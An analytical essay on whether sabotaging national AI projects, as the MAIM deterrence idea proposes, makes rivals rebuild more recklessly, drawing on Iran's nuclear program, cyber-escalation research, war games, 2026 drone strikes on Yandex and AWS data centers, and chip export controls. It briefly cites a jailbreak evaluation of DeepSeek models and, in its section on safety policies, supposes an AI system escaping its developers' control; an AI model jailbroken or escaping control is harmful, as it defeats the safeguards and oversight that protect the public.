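Such statements also serve as threats, since a government that wants better terms gains from seeming close to a bomb. It is also unclear who is making them. The website's account of the October order gave no date, place or picture of the meeting, and Isfahani notes that no verified photograph or recording of Mojtaba Khamenei has appeared since February. Iran has not announced a decision to build a weapon or a withdrawal from the treaty.

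The succession resembles those of militant groups whose dead leaders had been more cautious than their replacements. Ali Khamenei had the authority to overrule commanders who wanted a bomb, and the strike that killed him left those commanders stronger. But he was killed on the first day of a war, and the war would have strengthened the argument for a bomb even if he had lived. Senior figures in the Guards had said years earlier that Iran would have to build one if its survival were at stake. The evidence is not enough to separate the effect of the killing from the effect of the war.

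### Delay gained and visibility lost

The bombing did far more damage to Iran's program than sabotage ever had. FDD's brief argues that the strikes kept Iran from getting nuclear weapons and destroyed much of its capacity to enrich uranium and build a weapon. In December 2026, Iran had no known bomb and no known plant enriching uranium. The attackers also returned after eight months, so Iran has had to rebuild under constant threat. In the model of destroyed compute, delays were likewise much longer when the attacker kept hitting new equipment. It is harder to know whether the strikes prevented a bomb, because Iran had been able to try for years and had stopped short, so it might not have built one anyway.

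Any delay from the attacks has to be weighed against what outsiders can no longer observe. One way to compare them is by warning time, which is the time a state needs to finish a weapon minus the time others need to notice that it has started. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state needs eight months to build a bomb and inspectors would notice after one. Other states have seven months to respond. If an attack raises the time needed to 20 months, but without inspectors nobody notices for 15, the others have only five months to respond, even though the attack slowed the program by a year. An attack increases warning time only if it delays the weapon by more than it delays detection.

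Israeli and American intelligence services know a great deal about Iran, as the killing of so many of its leaders and scientists shows, and might notice within weeks. If so, the attacks would have increased the warning time. But the services and the IAEA still do not know for certain whether the uranium survived or where the Isfahan plant is. Chatham House adds that when each side relies on its own intelligence, there are no agreed facts from which to negotiate, so the delay is harder to use.

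The uranium matters so much because it stores work already done. The strikes destroyed machines that had taken years to build, but the uranium those machines had enriched takes up little space, and a much smaller plant could finish enriching it. Stored model weights are similar, and they are easier to hide. With far fewer chips, an AI program might be unable to train a better model for some time, but it could still run its latest one in secret.

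Hendrycks and Khoja argue that early acts of sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line if other communication fails. Iran probably understood that others objected to its enrichment, but it still enriched to a higher level after the killing of Fakhrizadeh and again after the sabotage at Natanz. It had accepted strict limits only in a 2015 agreement that offered sanctions relief in return. Iran may have stopped enriching altogether after the 2025 bombing, but inspectors cannot confirm this.

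## Does an attack widen the conflict?

An attack on an AI project could start a wider conflict, which would affect how carefully the target rebuilds. Officials in a country at war want systems they can use soon, and they may worry less about a small chance of catastrophe next year than about losing a battle this month. They also have more reason to keep outsiders away. Iraq began its riskiest nuclear work in 1990, when it faced a new war, and not in the years just after Israel bombed its reactor. A war could also slow an AI program by depriving it of electricity, engineers or imported chips, but that would not necessarily make the program more careful.

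How far a conflict spreads probably depends on the means of attack. Iran answered two bombing campaigns with missiles and drones, while states have usually responded to cyberattacks mildly or not at all. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to rely on cyberattacks instead of missiles, so MAIM depends heavily on states continuing to show restraint after cyberattacks.

### How states have responded to cyberattacks

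In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), a Cato Institute paper, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. They sorted these into espionage, disruption (such as flooding a website with traffic until it fails), and degradation (damaging the target's networks or operations). Stealing a model's weights would count as espionage, and corrupting a training run as degradation.

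In 183 of the 272 cases, the target made no cyber response within a year. In 54 it made a minor one, such as defacing a website. Of the 35 stronger responses, 25 were connected with American counterattacks on Russian and Chinese hackers who had struck repeatedly. Most responses were about as severe as the original operation or milder, and some governments turned to sanctions or criminal charges instead.

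Cyber operations may even take the place of riskier acts. After Turkey shot down a Russian warplane, a wave of attacks flooded Turkish banks and government websites with traffic, which was much less dangerous than a Russian missile strike would have been. *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) describes cyber operations as an "offramp" from escalation. *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019) quotes Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution on an emerging consensus that cyberattacks are not unusually escalatory.

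The American cyber operations against North Korean missile tests are a close parallel to sabotaging an AI project. They neither set off a larger conflict nor stopped North Korea's weapons development. Only 11 of the 272 operations won even a temporary political concession, and in each case the attacker was also using other kinds of pressure. Targets may have reacted mildly partly because they had lost so little.

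The operations were also a selected sample, since about 85 percent were disruption or espionage, which governments could expect a rival to tolerate. If governments had regularly tried to cripple something their rivals considered vital, the responses might have been different. Valeriano and Jensen also doubted that the restraint would last. In 2018 the United States gave its military more freedom to launch offensive cyber operations, and they warned that this could change the unwritten rules.

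The same attack may be safe in calm times and dangerous in a crisis. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) describes cyber capabilities as a pressure valve in periods of relative peace, because they give leaders nonlethal options, but as a source of instability in an acute crisis. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022) adds that there is no experience of such operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. If the United States and China came to believe that one of them was months from superintelligence, they would probably already be in an acute crisis.

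MAIM would also require many attacks, since a single blow gains little time. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each act of sabotage has a 2 percent chance of starting a larger conflict and that the chances are independent. The chance that at least one of 20 attacks does so is

*1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33*,

or one in three. The true chance might fall as the target got used to sabotage, or rise as its patience ran out. Either way, a low rate of escalation per attack does not make a campaign safe.

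### Public support for hitting back

Leaders may hesitate to retaliate if the public doesn't want them to. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in 2019 that people were less willing to support retaliation after a cyberattack than after a physical attack with the same effects, according to *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later paper on covert attacks. Schneider's slides, published by the research company NSI in 2018, describe a similar experiment in which Americans each read one of nine versions of an attack on a US power plant. The versions varied the weapon (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the consequences, for example between economic losses and deaths.

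It is not clear why an attack widens the conflict. According to *Responding to Uncertainty*, cyber and conventional terrorism have similar psychological effects, so people are not indifferent to cyberattacks. The scale of a cyberattack also seems to affect how much retaliation people support.

In an experiment reported in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), 800 people recruited online chose how to respond to a crisis. About 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent preferred a more aggressive offensive response. In a related war game, players acting as China's leaders also tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments.

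These results suggest that a government whose AI project suffered a cyberattack would face little public pressure to start a war. It might face more after a missile strike on a data center, especially if people died. But the public would know little about a sabotaged training run, and a few officials with secret estimates of what the country had lost would decide whether to retaliate. An official who thinks the country's independence depends on the project has a reason to retaliate that few survey respondents share.

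### Cyberattacks in a nuclear crisis

War games can give players higher stakes and more time to argue than surveys can. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran the same game with 580 players in 115 teams, in countries including the United States, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbor. In the first scenario, the neighbor seized a disputed region. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons.

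The researchers varied only what each team knew about hacking. Some teams learned that they had secret access to the neighbor's nuclear command system and a high probability of cutting off the neighbor's ability to launch. Some learned that the neighbor had the same access to theirs. Others learned both or neither.

| The team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
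|---|---|---|
| It could hack the neighbor | 41% | 21% |
| Each could hack the other | 38% | 11% |
| The neighbor could hack it | 28% | 0% |
| Neither could hack the other | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only 9 percent did in the second. The percentages in the last column are therefore based on the decisions of about ten teams at most. Still, teams that could hack tended to make more aggressive plans, while teams that feared being hacked did not. Players who knew their own system was vulnerable often said this made them more cautious about nuclear weapons, partly because they doubted the weapons would work.

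Many teams that feared losing control of their weapons also planned to let lower-ranking commanders launch them or to automate the launch. One team told its commanders to launch after a successful attack on the command system, even if no nuclear weapon had gone off. These players gave up safety and human control to make sure they could strike back. Managers of an AI program who expected sabotage could be similarly tempted, for example to let software detect and counter intrusions without human approval.

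Players also trusted their own cyberweapons more than they feared the neighbor's, although the game described both in nearly identical terms, with equal caveats. In the second scenario, more than 30 percent of the teams without access to the neighbor's system still planned a cyberattack on it. A government might similarly overrate its ability to disable a rival's AI project.

Mutual vulnerability deterred players from hacking only while the crisis was mild. In the first, milder scenario, 45 percent of the teams that could hack without being hacked did so, compared with about half that share of the vulnerable teams. In the second, more severe scenario, the vulnerable teams hacked slightly more often than the others, at 92 percent compared with 82 percent. MAIM also depends on mutual vulnerability, and states would be relying on it when tension was highest.

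Hacking sometimes accompanied heavier attacks instead of replacing them. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to attack the neighbor's nuclear forces. Twenty planned to use only hacking, 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and 4 planned conventional attacks without it. About half the teams that planned to hack therefore meant the cyberattack to open a larger one. The teams were already facing an invasion, though, which is a stronger reason for air strikes than a rival's training run.

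The game could not show a spiral of retaliation, because nobody played the neighbor and the researchers did not tell teams the results of their plans. The researchers also made the cyberweapon stronger than a real one would probably be, reasoning that if it had no effect on players, a weaker one probably wouldn't either.

An attack on an AI project could alarm the people who control nuclear forces even if it were not aimed at those forces. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, warns that a state could mistake cyber espionage for an attack and wrongly conclude that its nuclear deterrent is in danger. The risk would grow if armed forces ran their own systems in the data centers that train frontier models.

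### War games about AI

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game in which teams play governments and AI companies in a race toward very powerful AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), players whose governments seemed to be falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its system. The designers also found that companies tended to stress safety when talking to governments and neglect it internally. That carelessness came from the race, so a program that was reckless late in such a game might have been reckless even without an attack.

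*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise on a scenario called Two Moonshots, which asked participants how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Someone following those procedures might notice that the intelligence was wrong or that nobody had planned for retaliation.

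The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a war game that starts with an attack on an AI project and continues through several rounds of rebuilding. Recent exercises tend to use cyberattacks in more familiar crises. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran one on Taiwan, described in its *Red Kraken*. Members of the US Congress played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. Such an agent can imitate what China has done before, but none of those operations was a response to losing a frontier AI project.

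### Is deterrence by sabotage stable?

Soon after MAIM was published, three RAND researchers challenged its idea of a standoff based on sabotage in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They argued that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also argued that neither country is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. One of the three later restated the main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

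The first objection implies that the attacks least likely to start a war are also the least useful. The mild responses to past cyberattacks followed limited operations, whereas a long delay would require repeatedly destroying compute or chip factories.

In an essay on preventing attacks on AI projects, Karl Mueller argues that nuclear weapons may do much to discourage a large strike on American or Chinese AI, because the attacker could not rule out a nuclear response. A limited or ambiguous attack below some threshold carries little such risk, but neither side knows in advance exactly where that threshold is. The essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

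Mueller argues that the leader in an AI race could not deter attacks just by threatening the attacker's own AI, because a state that is losing might gladly give up its weaker project to destroy the leader's. The leader therefore has to threaten something the attacker values more than its AI sector, and carrying out that threat would widen the conflict. If the leader retaliated only against the attacker's AI, the exchange could wreck both projects and leave the rivals evenly matched, which *Racing to the Precipice* treats as the most dangerous position.

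Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race is dangerous with or without MAIM, which is a good reason to discuss the escalation ladder now. If rivals are going to attack each other's projects anyway, a shared understanding of what each step means will help, as long as it doesn't make the attacks more frequent.

An attack might widen the conflict, because a clear rule shows an attacker what it can get away with. Mueller notes that explicit red lines make a threat of retaliation more credible but also let an opponent safely go right up to the line. An escalation ladder that places covert sabotage on a low rung could be taken as permission for it. To contain the conflict, the target would also have to accept the damage without skipping steps, and a government that had just lost its most important project might not consider itself bound by the attacker's ranking.

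Signals are also hard to read in a crisis. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Michael Swaine (2026) describes a private crisis simulation he helped organize, in which the American team thought it was showing restraint but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. In slides for NSI, Schneider notes that war games had produced no evidence that cyber operations work as signals, partly because victims find it hard to connect the damage to a particular act. A rival might therefore miss the warning that Hendrycks and Khoja expect early sabotage to give, or mistake it for something worse.

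An agreed ladder would address the misunderstanding that Swaine saw, since both sides would have discussed the steps in calmer times. The United States and China do talk about AI, which was on the agenda when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026 (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). But agreeing on which acts of sabotage are tolerable would be much harder than agreeing to keep talking, because each side would have to admit that it plans to commit them.

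### When survival seems to be at stake

States have little reason to risk war over a hacked website, but they may see an AI project differently if they think their survival depends on it. James Fearon, in another essay in the same collection, argues that AI won't decide which states survive, at least between countries with nuclear weapons. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces protect it from invasion by far stronger states, and Fearon thinks AGI will not change this.

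To escape a nuclear-armed rival's threat, the owner of AGI would need either to destroy nearly all the rival's weapons at once or to stop nearly all of them in flight. Destroying them would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse. Decoys, hidden launchers and better protected communications would make it harder. Missile defense would face similar problems, and a determined state could smuggle weapons into the other country instead. Fearon concludes that the prospect of a rival getting AGI first doesn't justify panic, a costly race or a preventive attack.

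Fearon's argument contradicts the idea of a strategic monopoly, one of the motives behind MAIM. Fearon concedes that there would be no obvious defense against an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, but thinks planning around unlimited powers is pointless. The argument seems strongest for the first years after a breakthrough, when the owner would still have to build weapons, test them and train people to use them while its rivals took countermeasures. It is also more about invasion and coercion than about economic decline or propaganda, which a government might fear almost as much.

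If leaders accepted Fearon's view, they would have less reason to attack an AI project or to rebuild one recklessly, and the restraint seen after ordinary cyberattacks would be a better guide to how they would respond. But Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. RAND's research on preventive attack, summarized in the newsletter Import AI, finds the risk highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting lead for whoever builds it first.

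Even Fearon's account allows for a dangerous crisis. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if its army is weaker. If two governments both believed their survival depended on AI, both would accept a high risk of nuclear war.

Mueller thinks such a war is unlikely, because leaders usually avoid gambles they recognize as large, and China might prefer to let the United States build AGI first, steal what it could and put the technology to better use. Mueller also thinks the American AI industry is too big and varied for a few small strikes to cripple. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making it even more resilient.

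Mueller worries about the precedent of Japan in 1941, when its leaders attacked a stronger country out of strategic desperation, with disastrous results for them. A government that expected a decisive defeat in AI might reason the same way, before or after an attack on its project. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for it and to look for ways to make its rivals' position more bearable. Avoiding exaggeration will be difficult, because AI companies attract investment by promising that AGI will transform the world, and foreign governments hear those promises too.

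## How AI developers have responded to attack and pressure

In 2026 armed forces attacked data centers in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia. There is no sign that any attacker aimed at a leading AI project, and the sites mostly ran everyday services such as payments, email and maps. These attacks are still the closest thing to a direct test, because the operators had to decide whether to rebuild, move, hide or leave. AI developers have also faced nonviolent pressure from American limits on chip exports and from competitors who take fewer precautions.

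### Staying or leaving in the Gulf

In March 2026, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, the strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. In September, AWS concluded that it could not recover data that customers had stored only at two of the sites. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions using backups or copies they could still reach.

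AWS has committed to replacing the damaged equipment, so it does not plan to leave. The backers of Stargate UAE, a much larger AI project first planned as a ten-square-mile campus, may be less willing to stay. The project is reportedly under review, and Iran has threatened it by name. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

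A foreign company that gives up a site in the Gulf after an attack can put the same chips in another country. It keeps its computing power and has no particular reason to test its models less. A government with a national AI program can't move abroad, so its choices are closer to the ones Russia faced in October.

### Three strikes on Yandex

Yandex, a Russian technology company, runs search, maps, taxis and payments, and a cloud service with about 64,000 customers. Between October 8 and 11, Ukrainian drones hit three of its six data centers, in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. "We always respond in kind," President Volodymyr Zelensky told reporters. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) traces the attacks to Russian strikes in late September, which damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers. One strike cut off fixed-line internet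 for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Russia claimed that the Ukrainian centers supported Ukraine's armed forces.

Two of the sites shut down completely, and the third lost several modules. People in at least six countries had trouble with Yandex's services. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that the outage affected an airport, news sites and glucose monitoring for people with diabetes.

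Yandex's consumer services recovered much faster than its cloud service. By October 11 search, maps, taxis and email were coming back, though payments were not, according to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026). Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» почти полностью восстановил доступ к данным клиентов Yandex Cloud* (2026) reported that Yandex had restored about 90 percent of its cloud customers' data by October 23. By November 10 it had restored about 97 percent. The remaining 3 percent is permanently lost, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). Customers who had turned on automatic backups lost nothing.

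Replacing the equipment will take longer still. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) cites an industry source who expected deliveries to take up to six months, and others in the market who thought it nearly impossible to get many servers before the end of the year. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026) reported that Yandex withdrew its 2026 financial forecast on October 29.

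### What happened to the training machines

The attacks did reach an AI program, though not a leading one. Yandex trains its language models on three supercomputers, two in Sasovo and one in Vladimir. It installed them in 2020 and 2021, and they use Nvidia A100 chips, which were several generations old by 2026. In June 2026 they ranked 101st, 134th and 161st on the Top500, a public list of the world's fastest supercomputers. A Kremlin-aligned university estimates that Russian AI is as much as three to five years behind that of the United States and China.

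Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026), published on October 15, republishes interviews with four outside specialists, who expected severe damage. The data centers cool their servers with filtered outside air, so smoke from a fire could have carried soot onto the circuit boards. Soot conducts electricity and can short-circuit the boards, and the products of a fire can also corrode them. Cleaning could take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years because they are scarce.

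Eleven days later Yandex announced that none of the three machines had been damaged. It had taken them out of the struck buildings and was setting them up at new sites to continue training language models, according to ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* (2026). Neither account is conclusive, because the specialists were reasoning from the cooling system and the reports of fire, and Yandex has a commercial interest in reassuring customers and investors. Yandex's AI program lost some weeks of computing if the company is right, and years if the specialists are, mainly because Russia can't easily buy new chips. Either way, the length of the delay depends on the supply of chips, as in the model of destroyed compute.

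### Dispersing, hardening and hiding

Yandex recovered largely because of preparations it had made before the attack. Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said the company quickly moved its key systems to reserve sites it had already prepared, and that the ministry helped it find more. Yandex has since been spreading its cloud service across new independent sites in Russia's regions, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). It also signed agreements with three rival cloud companies to speed up the transfer of affected customers.

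By October 25, less than three weeks after the first strike, the ministry had approved recommendations for protecting data centers, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026). Strategic centers, defined as those whose damage would disrupt the work of government for at least an hour, should go underground or into bunkers if they are still under construction. Existing centers should become harder to see from the air and get layered defenses. Some operators have already put up anti-drone nets. The full set of measures could raise prices by as much as 10 percent.

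This supports the prediction that an attacked government will try to go underground, and shows how quickly officials can reach that conclusion. But these are only recommendations, and they offer no protection until they are carried out. They also leave existing data centers where they are, which fits the view that moving the whole industry underground would take too long.

Yandex also tried to hide, concealing four data centers on its own maps on the day of the first strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *"Яндекс" приховав на картах дата-центри у чотирьох областях РФ*. Two more strikes followed within three days. Hiding a building whose location is already known does little against an enemy with satellites, though it makes the site harder for ordinary outsiders to find. Now that Yandex has moved its training machines, it could hide them more effectively, for instance by withdrawing them from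 the Top500, but there is no report that it has done so.

There is little evidence about how AI developers behave after an attack. Yandex now turns on backups by default for new virtual machines, which is more careful than its earlier practice. It also changed its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drone strikes, which leaves customers with more of the risk. Neither change concerns how the company tests its AI models, and published accounts of the strikes cover data, equipment and service but not testing.

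The conflict did widen, at least to more data centers. Within a week of the first strike, Ukrainian drones attacked a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building, and they later attacked facilities of the Federal Tax Service. But Russia and Ukraine had been at full-scale war for more than four years and had already accepted far greater risks than a dispute over data centers poses. Retaliation in kind would be a bigger step for two countries at peace.

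### Chip controls as a test of denial

The United States has tried to slow China's AI development without violence by restricting its access to compute. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and it tightened the rules a year later. These controls limit the supply of new chips, which matters more in the compute model than the chips a country already has. They are also public, so China knows who is responsible and why. Washington has applied them inconsistently. In 2025 it blocked and then allowed sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, and that December it agreed to allow sales of a stronger one.

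Chinese developers responded partly by getting more out of the chips they had. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which were made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips to comply with the first US export controls. DeepSeek's engineers wrote low-level code to manage that traffic and built a model that uses only about a twentieth of its parameters at a time. They estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

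The controls probably influenced which problems the engineers worked on. But they can't account for all the savings, because developers everywhere, including those with plenty of chips, had been cutting the compute needed for a given result by roughly two-thirds a year.

Some developers turned to Chinese chips, chiefly Huawei's, with mixed results. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. Others got around the rules. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 CNAS report on chip smuggling, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a best guess of 140,000. The chip restrictions hindered and delayed the leading Chinese projects but did not end any of them.

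Several of these developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, also released their model weights for anyone to download. A company short of chips gains from letting other people run its models on their own hardware, and free models win users abroad. Open release also lets outsiders examine a model much more closely than they could if the developer kept the weights. But it makes mistakes harder to correct, because the developer can't recall the files, and it lets users remove the safeguards. These Chinese companies became more open about their models under pressure, while Yandex, under attack, became more secretive about its buildings. Export controls give a company much less reason for secrecy than the threat of drone strikes does.

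### Did the controls make Chinese developers less careful?

Existing measurements of Chinese models' safety don't answer this question. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. Under a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 percent.

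That is a large gap between companies at one moment, and it may have nothing to do with chips. DeepSeek may have cared less about refusals, or had less practice with them. To find the effect of the controls, researchers would need to know how Chinese developers behaved beforehand. There is almost no earlier behavior to compare, because the controls began less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and DeepSeek did not exist until 2023.

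Other signs suggest slight improvement under pressure. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments that included testing their models and disclosing some information about them. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that grades developers on safety, gave DeepSeek an F in its summer 2025 index and a D in the next one, that December. The higher grade could reflect a change in the questions or the graders as easily as a change in the company.

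A chip shortage could in principle make a developer less careful, since safety tests use the same hardware as training and serving customers. It could also slow the developer down, leaving more time for tests. Developers that fall behind may take bigger technical risks, as the theory of races predicts, but DeepSeek's savings came from better engineering of a familiar kind of model and did not require letting AI systems run its research unsupervised.

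### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Leading Western developers publish policies on the tests and safeguards a model needs before they train or release it. Several allow the developer to do less if its competitors do less. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

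Anthropic had reserved a similar right in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that this would add little to the existing risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

The argument about added risk is reasonable for misuse. If criminals can already get dangerous instructions from one company's model, another company's refusal to give the same instructions protects few people. It is much weaker for loss of control, because each additional system can fail on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one poorly tested system has a 5 percent chance of escaping its developers' control. If a second company releases an equally risky system and the chances are independent, the chance that at least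 one escapes is

*1 − 0.95² = 0.0975*,

nearly twice as high. A policy that makes no distinction between the two dangers would allow a company to loosen its safeguards against both on the strength of an argument that fits only the first.

In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its policy further by dropping its promise to stop training whenever the required safeguards were not ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that such one-sided commitments no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead. Under the new policy, as *TIME* described it, the company would consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

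These clauses depend on what competitors do, so an attack could trigger them only indirectly. If saboteurs set back a careful company and a less careful competitor released its model first, the careful company would have a reason to hurry and a written policy that allowed it to. A government that took over the project could ignore the policy, since it is a promise that the company made to the public and can rewrite.

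Anthropic then slowed down voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research continued, but Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

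The decision is evidence that a developer in a close race can take a precaution that slows it down, which the leader in *Racing to the Precipice* had little room to do. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of the research went on. The company also chose the timing itself, under no threat and with its chips, staff and revenue intact. Its decision is therefore a poor guide to what the same managers would do after a rival state had destroyed their data center, when they would be behind and perhaps no longer in charge.

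### What strategists advise the defender to do

Two proposals from RAND researchers would have a leading AI country prepare to absorb attacks, whereas MAIM would have it remain exposed to them. AGI Rideout, by Frelinger and Mueller, draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They think the danger comes from an all-out race in which competitors expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, and keep as many options open as it can, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

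Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium." Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so that no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. Mazarr therefore sees less to gain from a preventive attack and worries more about separate harms, such as an AI-designed pathogen or an attack on infrastructure. Under the proposal, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Washington would also learn as much as it could about Chinese AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make American society better able to withstand AI-related harm. To protect the AI industry, Mazarr lists hiding and dispersing parts of it, actively defending it, hardening likely targets and building in redundancy.

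Mazarr argues that MAIM misreads the Cold War. Nuclear peace rested on each side's confidence that it could strike back after an attack, while MAIM relies on a standing threat to strike first. A country whose AI program can survive an attack has less need to panic, and its rival has less reason to attack. By the earlier calculation, a country whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year would need about eight months to regain its old level after losing 90 percent of it. If the compute were spread evenly over ten sites and the attacker destroyed one, recovery would take about five weeks, a delay few governments would risk a war to cause.

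Hiding AI projects would leave other states knowing less about them. It helps careful and reckless programs equally, and outsiders can't tell which is which. Mazarr's advice also works against itself if both countries follow it, because China would be hiding its projects while the United States tried to watch them. A rival may read a sudden move into bunkers as preparation for a race, as Hendrycks and Khoja do. Mazarr relies on promises and transparency to counter such fears, but admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

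Developers may be able to get most of the gain in stability without secrecy. Copies in other places protected AWS's and Yandex's customers. Yandex's reserve sites kept its key systems running, while the concealed maps did not stop the next two strikes. Backups, spare capacity and air defenses make an attack less rewarding without preventing inspectors from testing a model. Dispersal makes inspection harder because there are more places to check, and secret sites are the hardest to inspect.

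Nuclear arms control offers a partial solution. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to count each other's missile submarines without learning where they were at sea. AI powers could similarly declare their total compute and let inspectors test a copy of each leading model at an agreed place, while keeping the locations of their backups secret. This would let outsiders judge how careful a program was without giving them a list of targets. It would not catch a government that trained a second model at an undeclared site, and copying a model file in secret is much easier than secretly building a submarine.

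Anyone who wants resilience without secrecy has a strong reason to arrange it before the first strike. In calm times, a country can disperse its projects, open them to testing, and present both as one policy. After an attack, officials are likely to want protection immediately and to see inspectors as a possible source of leaks, as Iranian officials did when the IAEA asked to service its cameras at Karaj.
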